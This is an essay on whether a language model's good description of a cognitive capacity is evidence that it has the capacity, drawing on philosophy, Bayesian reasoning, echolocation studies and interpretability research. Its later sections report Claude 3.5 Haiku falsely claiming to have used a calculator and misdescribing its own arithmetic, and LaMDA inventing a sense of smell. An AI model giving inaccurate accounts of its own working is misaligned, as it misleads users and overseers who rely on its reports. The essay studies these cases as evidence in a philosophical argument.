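# Does describing a cognitive capacity show that a language model has it?

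## The inference from describing a capacity to having it

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns it learned from a very large body of writing. These models often give good answers to questions about how the human mind works. Suppose someone asks one how readers work out what the author of a story meant. It replies that readers start from the literal sense of the words, notice where the words fit badly with the events around them, distinguish the author from the narrator, draw on what they know about the genre and period, and settle on the meaning that makes the writer's choices sensible. Because this description is mostly accurate, the person concludes that the model can itself work out what an author meant.

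Does that follow? A capacity, in the sense that matters here, is something a system can do reliably across a range of cases. Working out authorial intention (what the author of a text meant readers to understand or feel by it) is one such capacity. Written out in full, the inference runs:

1. The model gave a good account of how readers work out an author's intention.
2. Only a system that can work out authors' intentions could give such an account.
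3. So the model can work out authors' intentions.

People who draw the inference rarely state line 2, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Line 2 is false as a general rule about capacities, since a biologist can describe echolocation without being able to echolocate. A defender of the inference could reply that mental capacities are a special case, or could make the weaker claim that a system with the capacity is more likely to give a good account of it than a system without it. Under the weaker claim, the account is evidence of the capacity rather than proof, and the remaining question is how strong that evidence is.

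The missing premise is easy to overlook because, among people, explaining a thing well and being able to do it often go together. Teachers set essay questions partly for that reason. The philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a man named Kevin who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. The natural test is to hand him some vases, but they note that one could also ask him to list the general features that set Ming vases apart, without showing him any. Which test to trust depends on its construct validity, meaning how well it measures the intended ability. Kevin's list would be better evidence that he can spot forgeries if he had learned the features by handling vases than if he had learned them from an auction catalogue.

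It is hard to know which of those two Kevins a language model resembles more. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, point out that a test which is valid for people depends on assumptions about how people's minds work. A model may pass the same test in some other way, so passing need not show that it has the same capacity. They are discussing tests that require a verdict on a particular case, but the worry looks at least as serious for a test that requires only an explanation.

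### Describing, judging and using

In a made-up story, a landlord visits a tenant in January who is behind on her rent, and he takes one of her two blankets as payment. The narrator, who collects rents for him, calls him the most generous man in the county. A model could do three different things that bear on what the author of the story meant.

A language model could give a general description of what a capacity is and how it works, as a textbook does. The reply about literal sense, narrators and genre was a description of this kind. It mentions no particular story and would apply equally well to any story.

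It could give a case judgement, a verdict on a particular new case that takes some exercise of the capacity. Asked what the author meant by "the most generous man in the county", the model might answer that readers should see the landlord as mean and should start to distrust the narrator. If the story is new, no textbook contains that answer. (How new is new enough is a fair question. A toady praising a cruel master is a stock device, and a model might have met a hundred stories much like this one.)

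The model could also use the capacity unprompted, in the course of another task. Someone might ask for a fifty-word blurb for the back cover without mentioning intentions or irony. If the blurb promises a heart-warming tale of a kindly landlord, the model has missed what the author was doing, even if it would have interpreted the line correctly when asked. Unlike the question "what did the author mean by this?", the request for a blurb contains no hint that there is something to work out.

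The same split appears in research on theory of mind, which Millière and Buckner define as the ability to understand and attribute mental states to oneself and others, and to recognise that other people's may differ from one's own. In the classic test story, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a blue cupboard, and someone moves it to a green one while he is out. A child who says that Maxi will look in the blue cupboard has distinguished Maxi's belief from the facts. The blanket story requires the reader to make more distinctions of this kind, between what the narrator believes (or pretends to), what the author thinks of the landlord, and what the author wants the reader to think.

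*Agentic Large Language Models*, a graduate textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), separates literal theory of mind, which is predicting someone's mental state in words, from functional theory of mind, which is behaving in line with the prediction. Both involve particular people and situations, so they correspond roughly to case judgement and use, and general description is even further removed from use. One explanation the book considers for gaps between literal and functional theory of mind is that models use the relevant knowledge only when the context looks like a theory-of-mind problem. If that is right, a model could do well on every direct question about the blanket story and still write the bad blurb.

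### What it can mean to have a capacity

People who disagree about whether a model "can" attribute intentions sometimes mean different things by the word. The most practical meaning is that the model reliably succeeds when set to the task. Harding and Sharadin call this a "capability" and say, roughly, that a model has it if it would reliably succeed if it tried. Their full definition requires some set of background conditions, such as a way of wording the prompt, under which the following holds reliably across the range of relevant questions: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is aiming at the task, the output is a success. "Trying" here is shorthand for that explanation and doesn't imply that the model has a will.

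Trying matters because a high score can be a coincidence. Kevin might sort every vase correctly because he had already seen them all with their labels, or because he was sorting by wear and tear and the forgeries happened to be the battered ones. Harding and Sharadin give a parallel case in which a language model is told to output 57 whatever it is asked next, and is then asked for the sum of 23 and 34. It gives the right answer without doing any addition.

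They propose a test to weed out such cases. The output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when an irrelevant detail changes. The model in the example fails this test because it still gives 57 when 23 is replaced with 24. In the blanket story, if the landlord brought the tenant a third blanket and waived the rent, the model should interpret the narrator's praise as sincere. Moving the story to another county should not affect the interpretation.

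This test is hard to apply to fiction. Harding and Sharadin concede that for some capabilities that depend on meaning, such as translation, any change to the input may be relevant. The same seems true of an author's choice of words. Replacing "the most generous man in the county" with "a generous man" weakens the irony, so a model that changed its verdict might be reading well. More generally, Harding and Sharadin concede that no test of behaviour can separate two capabilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, and that telling them apart may require looking inside the model.

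In a second sense, having a capacity means having an internal competence that underlies the success. Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, the underlying ability, from performance, what a system does on a given occasion. Millière and Rathkopf (2026), in *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, illustrate the distinction with two students. One does well on a test by cheating, without knowing the material. The other knows the material but fails because she is anxious. Competence is usually defined as internal knowledge, and a critic could object that only people have knowledge in the required sense. Millière and Rathkopf therefore define both terms without referring to knowledge. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success on a task, and competence is the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

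A competence of this kind need not resemble the human one. In their example, a giant table of memorised sums would not amount to competence at addition, because it is no help with a sum that is missing from the table. A general method for adding would amount to competence, even if no person adds that way. The equivalent question for authorial intention is whether the process inside a model when it reads the blanket story would also work on stories unlike any it has encountered.

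The two meanings are similar. Harding and Sharadin include the distinction between competence and performance in their own account, and Kevin keeps his ability when someone dims the lights. The meanings differ mainly in emphasis. The first is about what a system would do, and the second is about what in the system explains it. Evidence for one will usually be evidence for the other. How far we can infer competence from performance, or a lack of competence from failure, is a separate dispute.

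A third meaning of having a capacity involves conscious experience. Some people who doubt that a model "really" gets irony mean that it feels nothing when it reads an ironic line. Van Duijn and colleagues treat consciousness as separate from functional capacities such as theory of mind, which can in principle be present without it. This third meaning is best set aside, because the inference from describing to having concerns the first two. A model that reliably worked out what authors meant, by some general internal means, would have the capacity in both of those senses whether or not it felt anything.

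Know-how means knowing how to do something, as opposed to knowing facts about it. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of chess, where a person may know all the rules and still find it very hard to play a few moves forward in their head. People can also have know-how they can't describe. Most speak their first language grammatically but could not state its grammar. Something similar happens in language models. In an experiment discussed by Millière and Rathkopf, Hu and Frank tested models on pairs such as "every child has studied" and "every child have studied". They either asked the model which sentence was better English or simply compared the probabilities it gave to the two sentences. The models often did better when the probabilities were compared. So a model can be better at following a rule than at judging whether a sentence follows it.

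Writing a clear explanation is itself a skill. A model that explains how readers detect irony shows some skill, but it is an open question whether that skill has anything to do with detecting irony.

### How a model learns from text

Much of the disagreement comes back to how developers make these systems. They begin by collecting text from web pages, books, encyclopaedias and computer code, often trillions of tokens of it, according to van Duijn and colleagues. A token is a word or a piece of a word. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the internal numbers that fix its behaviour, so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. In symbols, training looks for the parameters Θ that make this sum as large as possible:

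L = Σᵢ log P(uᵢ | uᵢ₋ₖ, …, uᵢ₋₁; Θ)

Here uᵢ is the token at position i, and the model predicts it from the k tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text. In later, smaller stages, developers fine-tune the model on examples of instructions with good responses and adjust it towards the answers that people, or another model, prefer. They also reward correct answers directly in subjects such as mathematics and programming, where a machine can check the result more easily than it could check an answer about an author's intention.

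The formula treats all text alike, but the text includes two different kinds of material on intentions. Some of it, such as psychology textbooks, study guides and essays on irony, describes the capacity. Presumably, far more of it comes from people exercising the capacity or requires readers to exercise it. Van Duijn and colleagues observe that the plot of *Little Red Riding Hood* depends on a false belief, because the girl does not know that the wolf has replaced her grandmother in the bed. They suggest that fairy tales, novels and film scripts amount to a large training set for theory of mind, though nobody has yet mapped how models draw on it.

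A model gets better at predicting the next line of a study guide by learning what study guides usually contain. Keeping track of what the girl does not know may help it get better at predicting the next line of the fairy tale. Both kinds of learning happen in the same training run and change the same parameters, but the procedure does not guarantee that what the model learns from study guides is connected to what it learns from stories.

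## The case that a description shows only textbook knowledge

According to the textbook knowledge objection, a model can give a general description of a capacity, whether or not it has the capacity, because its training text contains many such descriptions. For example, imagine a model that had learned a great deal from study guides and nothing useful from stories. If asked how readers work out what an author meant, it would presumably still give the answer about literal sense, narrators and genre, because that answer appears many times in study guides.

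The objection is stronger without some claims that people tend to attach to it. It does not require the model to copy. A model could combine twenty textbooks, put the result in new words and pitch it at a ten-year-old, and all of that could still come from what it had learned about readers rather than from any ability to read. Nor does the critic have to say that the model knows nothing. She can grant that it knows the theory of interpretation as well as a professor does. She also doesn't have to say that the model lacks the capacity, only that the description is poor evidence either way. (It is easy to slide from "that doesn't show it can" to "so it can't", but the second claim needs evidence of its own.)

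Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The debate over understanding in AI's large language models*, report one scholar's view that language models are compressed stores of human knowledge, more like libraries or encyclopaedias than intelligent agents. A library with a good psychology section contains an account of how people detect irony, but that doesn't show that the library can detect irony. The critic doesn't need to claim that a model is only a store of knowledge, since it could be that and something else as well.

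The closest published argument is about feelings rather than abilities. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, leaked conversations in which the company's language model LaMDA generated statements that it had a deep fear of being turned off. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch discuss the case in an essay that YFile (2023), the news site of York University in Toronto, published in full. They argue that a person's report of fear is evidence of fear, but the same report from a model trained on vast amounts of human writing is not, because that writing already shows which descriptions of feelings people find believable. They call this the gaming problem and stress that it requires no intention to deceive. They compare it to a robot patient, built at Imperial College London for training doctors, that makes a pained face when someone presses on it. The robot registers the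 pressure and produces the expression a person would typically make, so its expression is no evidence of pain, although the same expression would be good evidence in a real patient.

Their argument also applies to descriptions of capacities, but an ability to interpret stories is harder to fake than sentience. Andrews and Birch think that gaming affects every verbal test of sentience, and tests of bodily behaviour too, because a system could in principle behave just like a sentient being and feel nothing. But a system that gave correct readings of one new story after another would be reliably interpreting stories, which is what having the capacity means in the practical sense. So the textbook knowledge objection is a reason to doubt descriptions as evidence of a capacity, but not to doubt behaviour in general.

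The argument does apply to judgements about particular cases that the training text already contains. Study guides explain that Swift was not seriously proposing that people eat babies in *A Modest Proposal*, so a model that says so may only be repeating the guides. Millière and Buckner discuss a similar problem in programming. There is evidence that GPT-4's training text included solutions to problems from the Codeforces contest, and the model did much worse on problems whose solutions it had not seen.

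Testing a model on new cases doesn't remove every doubt, either. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a test in which a model reads a short argument and picks which of two statements is consistent with it. BERT, an early language model, scored nearly as well as people. Researchers then found that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When they altered the test to remove these cues, BERT did little better than guessing. Relying on such cues is a different fault from repeating textbook knowledge, and better tests can expose it.

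### How far a description should move an estimate

Whether a description is evidence of a capacity depends on how likely the description would have been without it. Write D for "the system gives a good description" and C for "the system has the capacity". The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the description is if the system has the capacity than if it lacks it:

likelihood ratio = P(D | C) / P(D | not C)

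Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives:

odds of C after hearing D = odds of C before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% corresponds to odds of 3 to 7, or about 0.43.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose that before asking a model anything, someone thinks there is a 30% chance it can work out authors' intentions. A model that can do this would describe the ability well with probability 0.95, and one that can't, but has learned from the same textbooks, would do so with probability 0.90. A good description therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.45 and the estimate from 30% to about 31%.

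In whole numbers, 300 out of 1,000 such models have the capacity, and 285 of those describe it well. Of the 700 that lack it, 630 also describe it well. So only 285 of the 915 good descriptions, or 31%, come from models that have the capacity.

Now suppose a speaker has never read or heard anything about the subject. If she can work out what authors mean, she can pay attention to how she does it, so the probability of a good description can stay at 0.95. If she can't, she has almost nothing to draw on, so we can set the probability at 0.05. The likelihood ratio is now 19, and the estimated probability that she has the capacity rises from 30% to about 89%. Her description would be far better evidence than the model's, even if the two matched word for word.

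The 0.95 is generous to her, since plenty of people interpret stories well without knowing how they do it. But this doesn't matter much. If she would describe the capacity well with probability 0.38 when she has it and 0.02 when she lacks it, the ratio is still 19. A good description is strong evidence as long as people without the capacity rarely give one.

Animals are like the unread speaker in this respect. In the IEEE Spectrum interview *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch points out that a researcher who sees a mouse behave as if it were sentient doesn't have to worry that the mouse knows what humans find persuasive, but does have to worry about this with a language model.

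In principle, developers could make a model more like the unread speaker by keeping the relevant descriptions out of its training text. The philosopher Susan Schneider has proposed a test for machine consciousness that relies on a similar restriction, and Udell and Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, judge her proposals promising but flawed. To do this for authorial intention, developers would have to remove every review, essay and classroom discussion that explains how readers interpret texts, but keep the stories. Some explanation would surely remain, because stories also describe people misreading letters.

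This argument depends on the 0.90 figure, the assumed probability that a model without the capacity would still describe it well. If that probability were only 60%, the same description would raise the estimate from 30% to about 40%, a modest but real increase. The right figure depends on what the description contains. 0.90 may be too low for commonplaces found in every study guide, but it would be much too high for an account that got right a detail no textbook mentions. This is the best point to press for someone who thinks that describing a capacity is evidence of having it.

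Asking the model to describe the capacity repeatedly adds less evidence than the number of answers suggests. Ten good descriptions, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.06, would raise the estimate from 30% to about 42% if they were independent. They aren't independent, because a model that has the textbook knowledge for one answer has it for all ten.

A bad description would be more informative than a good one. With the original numbers, a model gives a bad description with probability 0.05 if it has the capacity and 0.10 if it lacks it. A bad description is therefore twice as likely without the capacity, and it lowers the estimated probability that the model has the capacity from 30% to about 18%.

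### The biologist and the bat

A biologist can explain how a bat finds a moth in the dark. The bat emits a high-pitched call and hears the echo after a delay that depends on the moth's distance. The biologist may know far more about this than any bat does and still be unable to find a moth this way herself.

The bat example shows that someone can describe a capacity without having it, but it is a less clear analogy for language models because the biologist has two separate disadvantages. She lacks the bat's equipment, since people can neither produce nor hear most bat calls, and she has never practised echolocation. The example makes the missing equipment look like the only reason she can't echolocate.

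Some people echolocate by clicking their tongues and listening for the echoes. Thaler, De Vos and colleagues (2019), in *Human Click-Based Echolocation of Distance*, tested eight blind people who had used mouth clicks every day for more than three years. They could detect a 3-centimetre change in the distance of an object half a metre away, and a 7-centimetre change at a metre and a half. When the echo was weaker, because the object was smaller or further away, they clicked more often and more loudly. So the biologist, assuming she has normal hearing, already has the physical equipment for human echolocation.

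She lacks training. Norman, Dodsworth and colleagues (2021), in *Human click-based echolocation*, trained 14 sighted and 12 blind people over ten weeks, in 20 sessions of two to three hours. In one task, the participant stood in front of two discs, one above the other, and had to say which was larger. Although the instructors had introduced the tasks and the mouth clicks beforehand, participants were right only 54% of the time in the first session, which is not reliably better than guessing. After each trial an instructor told them where the larger disc had been, and by the last session they were right 79% of the time. Three expert echolocators scored 91%, standing further from the discs than most beginners had at the start.

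On each trial the participants also had to guess before they clicked, and these guesses stayed at chance throughout the ten weeks, so they had evidently learned to use the echoes rather than hints from the room or the experimenter. They could also use the skill in virtual mazes they had not trained on. The study did not compare people who had read a lot about echolocation with people who had read little, so it doesn't rule out that reading helps. But knowing what to do was not enough for these beginners.

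Some professionals seem to learn to explain echolocation before they can do it well. Thaler, Di Gregorio and Foresteire (2023), in *6-hour Training in click-based echolocation changes practice in visual impairment professionals*, surveyed people who work with blind and partially sighted clients, four months after a one-day workshop with a lecture, questions and practical exercises. Of the 105 who replied, 103 said the workshop had changed their work. One wrote that she now understood how a pupil of hers used echoes to get around. Another had to work hard to make an effective click, but felt more confident explaining the benefits of echolocation to others. These are self-reports, and the researchers did not test how well anybody could echolocate. Still, one day is apparently enough to learn to give others useful information about a skill that beginners in the other study took weeks to acquire.

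The human case improves the analogy because it shows that describing a skill and having it can come from different kinds of learning, even in someone with the necessary equipment. It also raises the question of whether the model has practised, which is awkward for the critic. Pretraining on stories looks something like practice, because a correction follows every prediction. This may or may not give the model the ability to interpret stories. That ability is the point in dispute, whereas we know from other evidence that the biologist can't echolocate.

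### Capacities that need a body, and those that don't

How well the comparison holds depends on the capacity. Riding a bicycle and echolocating require a body. A model that only receives and produces text cannot do either, however well it describes them, so here the comparison with the biologist is exact. (Installing the model in a robot would create a different system, which would need its own tests.)

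Even in echolocation, though, part of the task does not require the body. In the virtual mazes that Norman and colleagues used, participants listened through headphones to recordings of clicks and echoes and moved around by pressing keys. They had to work out from the sound where the walls were, but they didn't have to produce the clicks. A computer given the same recordings might learn to do that. A text-only model fails at this part because it receives no sound.

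Other capacities, such as addition, translation and playing chess by written notation, consist in processing information. Working out what an author meant is mostly a capacity of this kind too. The reader of the blanket story receives a text and produces an interpretation. The model receives the same text and lacks no organ that the task requires. This removes half of the biologist's problem, but a model could still have learned the description without learning the skill.

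A critic might say that readers use their own experience to understand a story. Someone who has been cold at night knows what it means to lose a blanket in January. Mitchell and Krakauer report the more general view that language models can't understand what they write because they have no experience of the world and have learned only the form of language. Lack of experience might well make a model worse at interpreting some stories, but people have written a great deal about being cold, and the model's training text includes much of it. If the lack of experience matters to the capacity, the model should misread some stories, and researchers can look for those mistakes.

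Some capacities include an experience. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of a tickle. A model can use the word correctly, but it has never felt the sensation, and on the view they describe, understanding a tickle means connecting the word to a sensation rather than to other words. Thomas Nagel made a related point in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* (1974), arguing that even a complete account of a bat's nervous system would leave out what echolocating is like for the bat. For capacities of this kind, the comparison with the biologist is if anything too weak, because neither a good description nor a long run of correct verdicts shows that the system has the experience. There is also no agreed theory of consciousness to consult. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in his book *AI and Consciousness* that the evidence for the leading theories comes from humans and other vertebrates,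 and that extending them to AI systems is largely speculation.

Authorial intention does not seem to belong in this last group, even though authors often want readers to feel something. Working out that an author wanted readers to pity the tenant is different from pitying her. An atheist, for example, can tell that a hymn is meant to inspire reverence without feeling it. Some readers probably work out the intended feeling by noticing their own reaction. A model that feels nothing would have to use another method, but that would not make its answer wrong.

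### Ryle's chess pupil

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing how to do something is different from knowing facts. In *Knowing How and Knowing That* (1946), he imagined a clever chess player who teaches a stupid one every rule, maxim and trick that he can put into words. The pupil memorises all of it and can recite any of it on demand, but he still plays badly.

Ryle's opponent held that to act intelligently is to consider the relevant truths first and then act on them. Ryle replied that this leads to an infinite regress:

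1. Suppose that every intelligent act requires the person to consider some truth beforehand.
2. Considering truths is itself something a person can do intelligently or stupidly. The chess pupil may recall a sound maxim that has nothing to do with the position in front of him.
3. So considering the right truth intelligently would require him to consider another truth beforehand, about which maxims matter when.
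4. Considering that truth intelligently would require yet another, and so on without end.

If a player always needed another fact to apply the facts they already knew, nobody could make a good move. At some point the player must simply choose well, and Ryle concluded that this ability can't consist in knowing more facts.

The regress is a good description of what a textbook account of interpretation lacks. "Notice where the words fit badly with the events" is sound advice, but the noticing is the hard part. In the blanket story, a system could have this advice word for word and still not notice that the narrator's praise doesn't fit what the landlord does. Adding an instruction about how to notice misfits would leave the same difficulty, since the system would have to recognise when that instruction applied.

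In *Knowing How* (2001), Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson argued the opposite, that know-how is a kind of knowledge of facts. "She knows how to swim" has the same grammatical form as "she knows where to buy a newspaper", and knowing where to buy a newspaper is plainly knowing a fact, that a particular place sells them. Likewise, they said, knowing how to swim is knowing that a particular way of swimming is a way for you to swim.

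One reply to Ryle's regress is that a person doesn't have to consider a fact before acting on it. Someone who leaves a room acts on her knowledge that turning the knob opens the door, without stopping to think about it. That seems right, and it weakens Ryle's argument considerably.

But Stanley and Williamson also had to account for people like the chess pupil. A person who has never ridden a bicycle can watch a cyclist and know that *this* is a way for her to ride, without knowing how to ride. They said that to know how to ride, she must also know this fact under a "practical mode of presentation", which roughly means grasping it in the form that guides action. Some critics think this brings back Ryle's know-how under another name.

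On both Ryle's view and Stanley and Williamson's, a person can recite an accurate account and be unable to use it, so the question about language models depends little on who is right. Ryle's view allows that a model could have the facts about interpretation and lack the know-how. On Stanley and Williamson's view, it could have the facts in the form a textbook gives them but not in the form that guides interpretation. Stanley and Williamson also allow that someone can know how to do something without being able to do it. A pianist who loses her arms, for example, still knows how to play, so even know-how would not quite guarantee a capacity.

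A description can still be evidence of a capacity, even though the examples of the chess pupil and the biologist show that it isn't proof. Most people who can explain when to give up a bishop for a knight probably play chess reasonably well. How often language models can explain something they can't do is a separate question, and researchers have begun to measure this by asking models to define a concept and then use it.

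### Searle's Chinese room

John Searle's Chinese room is easy to confuse with the textbook knowledge objection. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), Searle imagined himself locked in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, which he can't read. The book tells him which symbols to pass back, based only on the symbols' shapes. His replies are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of the conversation. Searle argued that a computer running a program has nothing he lacks, so running a program is not enough for understanding.

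The best-known reply is that Searle is only one part of the system, and that the whole system, including the rule book, understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the book and do all the work in his head, and still not understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that a second system would then be running inside him, and that this second system would understand Chinese. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years.

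Searle's targets included programs that answered questions about stories. In his example, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burnt to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't state whether he ate it, but a reader can infer that he didn't, and a good program would give the same answer. Searle was willing to suppose that the program answered every such question correctly, but he held that it would still understand nothing.

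The textbook critic, by contrast, has seen the model's essay on how people answer questions about stories, but has not yet seen the model answer any. A long run of correct answers about new stories, with the shortcuts ruled out, should change her mind, though it need not persuade someone convinced by Searle. Rejecting Searle's argument therefore doesn't answer the textbook critic. A person who thinks that the room understands Chinese can still doubt that an essay about Chinese grammar shows that its author speaks Chinese.

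In the sense of "capacity" used here, John Searle's Chinese room has the capacity to answer questions in Chinese, whether or not it understands Chinese. Alan Turing proposed that an oral examination can show whether someone has merely learned answers by heart. His proposal is a better reply to critics who say a description shows only textbook knowledge than it is to Searle.

AI researchers are divided on the question closest to Searle's. Mitchell and Krakauer cite a 2022 survey of 480 language-processing researchers on whether a model trained only on text could, in principle, understand language in some non-trivial sense. Of these, 51% said yes and 49% said no. Researchers who disagree on this question could still agree on how strongly a good description of a capacity supports the claim that a model has it.

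### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

Critics and defenders mostly have to guess where a model's description comes from. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a case they could partly check. They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They then traced which of its internal features contributed to the answer. A feature is a pattern of activity inside the model that responds to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 6.

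The model had worked along two paths at once. One estimated that the answer was in the low nineties, at about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Combining the two results gives 95.

The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method children learn at school. When the researchers traced the answer again in this longer conversation, they found the same features as before and no sign of the school method.

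Claude 3.5 Haiku can add, and not just by recalling whole sums. The researchers found its feature for "6 plus 9" active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. In a table of astronomical observations, it helped predict that a measurement beginning at minute 6 and lasting about 39 minutes would end at minute 45. In a list of academic references, it helped predict a journal volume's year of publication from its number. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the last digit of the predicted year changed as expected.

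So the model could add, but its description of how it added didn't come from that ability. According to the researchers, the model learns to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process that shapes its internal machinery. Nothing in training requires its explanation to match its method. This is good evidence for the critic's high figure of 0.90, because if the talk of carrying the 1 came from text about arithmetic, a model that had learned the text but couldn't add would probably have produced the same description.

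The researchers also found the model describing a procedure it had not carried out. They gave it a problem that required the cosine of 23,423, which it could not compute directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, but it had no access to one, and the trace suggested that it had guessed.

Not every description was wrong, however. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, the model wrote that it would take the square root of 64, and the trace showed that it did. The researchers also acknowledge that their tracing method captures only part of what happens inside a model. The reply about carrying the 1 correctly described how to add two numbers, but the question "how did you get that?" was about the model's own working, which a general description does not cover.

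The example also counts against treating a false self-description as a sign of incapacity. The model could add, even though its account of how it did so didn't match its internal workings.

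## The case that a description is evidence of the capacity

A defender of the inference could answer the textbook knowledge objection by arguing that a system without the capacity would describe it well much less often than the critic assumes. Few defenders do this. Most cite what language models do in conversation as evidence that they have mental capacities. Someone can accept that inference from performance and still think that descriptions provide almost no evidence.

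The Google researcher Agüera y Arcas (2022) made an early case of this kind in *Do Large Language Models Understand Us?*, claiming that "statistics do amount to understanding, in any falsifiable sense". He drew on his conversations with Google's language model LaMDA. In one, he described Alice putting her glasses in a drawer and leaving the room, and Bob then hiding them under a sofa cushion. LaMDA correctly answered that Alice would look in the drawer first. In another, he wrote that he had dropped a bowling ball on a bottle "and it broke", and LaMDA took "it" to mean the bottle. When he wrote instead that he had dropped a violin on the bowling ball, LaMDA took "it" to mean the violin.

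These are judgements about particular cases, not descriptions. LaMDA also claimed to have a sense of smell and named Crete as its favourite island, but Agüera y Arcas did not accept those claims as true. LaMDA's developers had rewarded sensible, specific answers to such questions, so it made some up.

He suggested that we stop talking about "fake understanding" until someone can say how it differs from real understanding. The textbook critic can point to one difference that anyone can test. A system's understanding of irony is fake if it explains irony well but misreads every new ironic line.

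### Turing's oral examination

We often credit people with understanding a subject because they explain it well. A defender may ask why, if this is reasonable, we shouldn't judge a machine the same way.

Geoffrey Jefferson, a surgeon, had said that no machine could equal a brain until it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Turing (1950) replied that if the only way to know that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to know that a man thinks is to be that man. He added that in practice people assume that others think, and that they can use an oral examination to find out whether someone really understands a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion".

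Turing imagined a machine that has written the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. That reply applies a general rule about metre, which anyone could learn from a book. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which does scan, so the rule no longer settles the question. The machine says that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, and that Mr Pickwick, the cheerful hero of a Dickens novel, wouldn't mind the comparison. The machine replies that it doesn't think the examiner is serious, because "a winter's day" means a typical one and Christmas is special.

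Every question Turing's examiner asks is about a particular line, not about how comparisons work in poetry, and each later question undermines the reason the machine has just given. By the end, the machine has to judge what a reader would take "a winter's day" to mean. So Turing is defending inferring a capacity from performance under questioning, and explanations matter mainly because they give the examiner something to challenge.

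An examiner could question a model about the blanket story in the same way. The examiner could ask whether "the richest man in the county" would work as well as "the most generous man in the county". It wouldn't, because a rich man may well take a poor tenant's blanket, so the praise would no longer clash with what the landlord does. The examiner could also ask what would change if the narrator had stopped working for the landlord years ago. The narrator would then have less reason to flatter him, and readers might wonder whether the praise was sarcastic.

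One objection is that examinations work on people because people fail in particular ways. Teachers know which mistakes a confused student makes and choose questions that expose them. The idea of a keystone, a small set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if they understand the concept, makes this assumption explicit. A model might be confused in ways that no student is, and those questions could fail to detect this. Turing's dialogue has also been in print since 1950, so a model that gave the same answers today might be reciting them.

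The examiner can guard against recitation by choosing another poem. Unfamiliar kinds of confusion are harder to guard against, but Turing had in mind answers as "satisfactory and sustained" as those in his example, and long, varied questioning makes confusion harder to hide. Jefferson had dismissed artificial signs of feeling as "an easy contrivance". Turing thought this phrase suited a machine that played a recording of someone reading a sonnet, but not one that could keep answering like this. A description is closer to the recording if nobody asks follow-up questions about it.

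### Predicting a text by working out its author

A language model learns from text without observing what the writers believed or wanted. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, argues that it may still learn to infer these things, because inferring them helps it predict what comes next. On his simplified picture, a writer has beliefs and desires, forms an intention to communicate something, and puts it into words. The training text contains only the words, but they partly reflect the beliefs, desires and intention behind them. For example, to plausibly continue a sentence that begins "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", a model has to predict what else someone who believes this would believe.

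Andreas illustrated this with a toy encyclopaedia written by three types of author. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and O-type authors believe everything in both sets, even where the statements contradict each other. Each article lists statements that its single author believes.

A model can predict an article's next statement more accurately if it infers the author's type. Suppose the two sets of statements are the same size and don't overlap, and an article opens with four statements from set A. An A-type author always opens this way, and an O-type author does so one time in 16. Because the three types are equally common, the odds are 16 to 1 that the author is A-type, and the next statement will come from set A about 97% of the time. A model that ignored authorship would assign this a probability of 50%.

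Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without labeling them by author. He then used a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's internal states. The probe identified the type of author with 98% accuracy on new articles, using the network's state early in each article. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it produced A-type statements 89% of the time. The network had learned to represent the author, and this representation affected what it wrote.

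He is more cautious about real language models, saying that they sometimes form partial, approximate representations of a writer's beliefs, desires and intentions, which influence the text they produce. For instance, GPT-3 continued a story in which someone called Pat watches a bowling ball and a leaf dropped in a vacuum chamber. It had Pat predict that they would fall at the same rate when Pat was a physicist, and that the ball would land first when Pat had never seen the demonstration. But it also continued "I never ate grilled cheese before my mother died" with the contradictory claim that the mother had always made it when the narrator was a child. GPT-3 is long out of date, but the argument is about training in general.

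If Andreas is right, training gives a model some of the practice at interpretation that the biologist lacks at echolocation.

However, training rewards anything that predicts the words, and a method simpler than working out intentions might work. The toy encyclopaedia has only three types of author, and a few statements are enough to tell them apart. With real fiction, a model might get most of the predictive benefit from noticing the genre, period and style.

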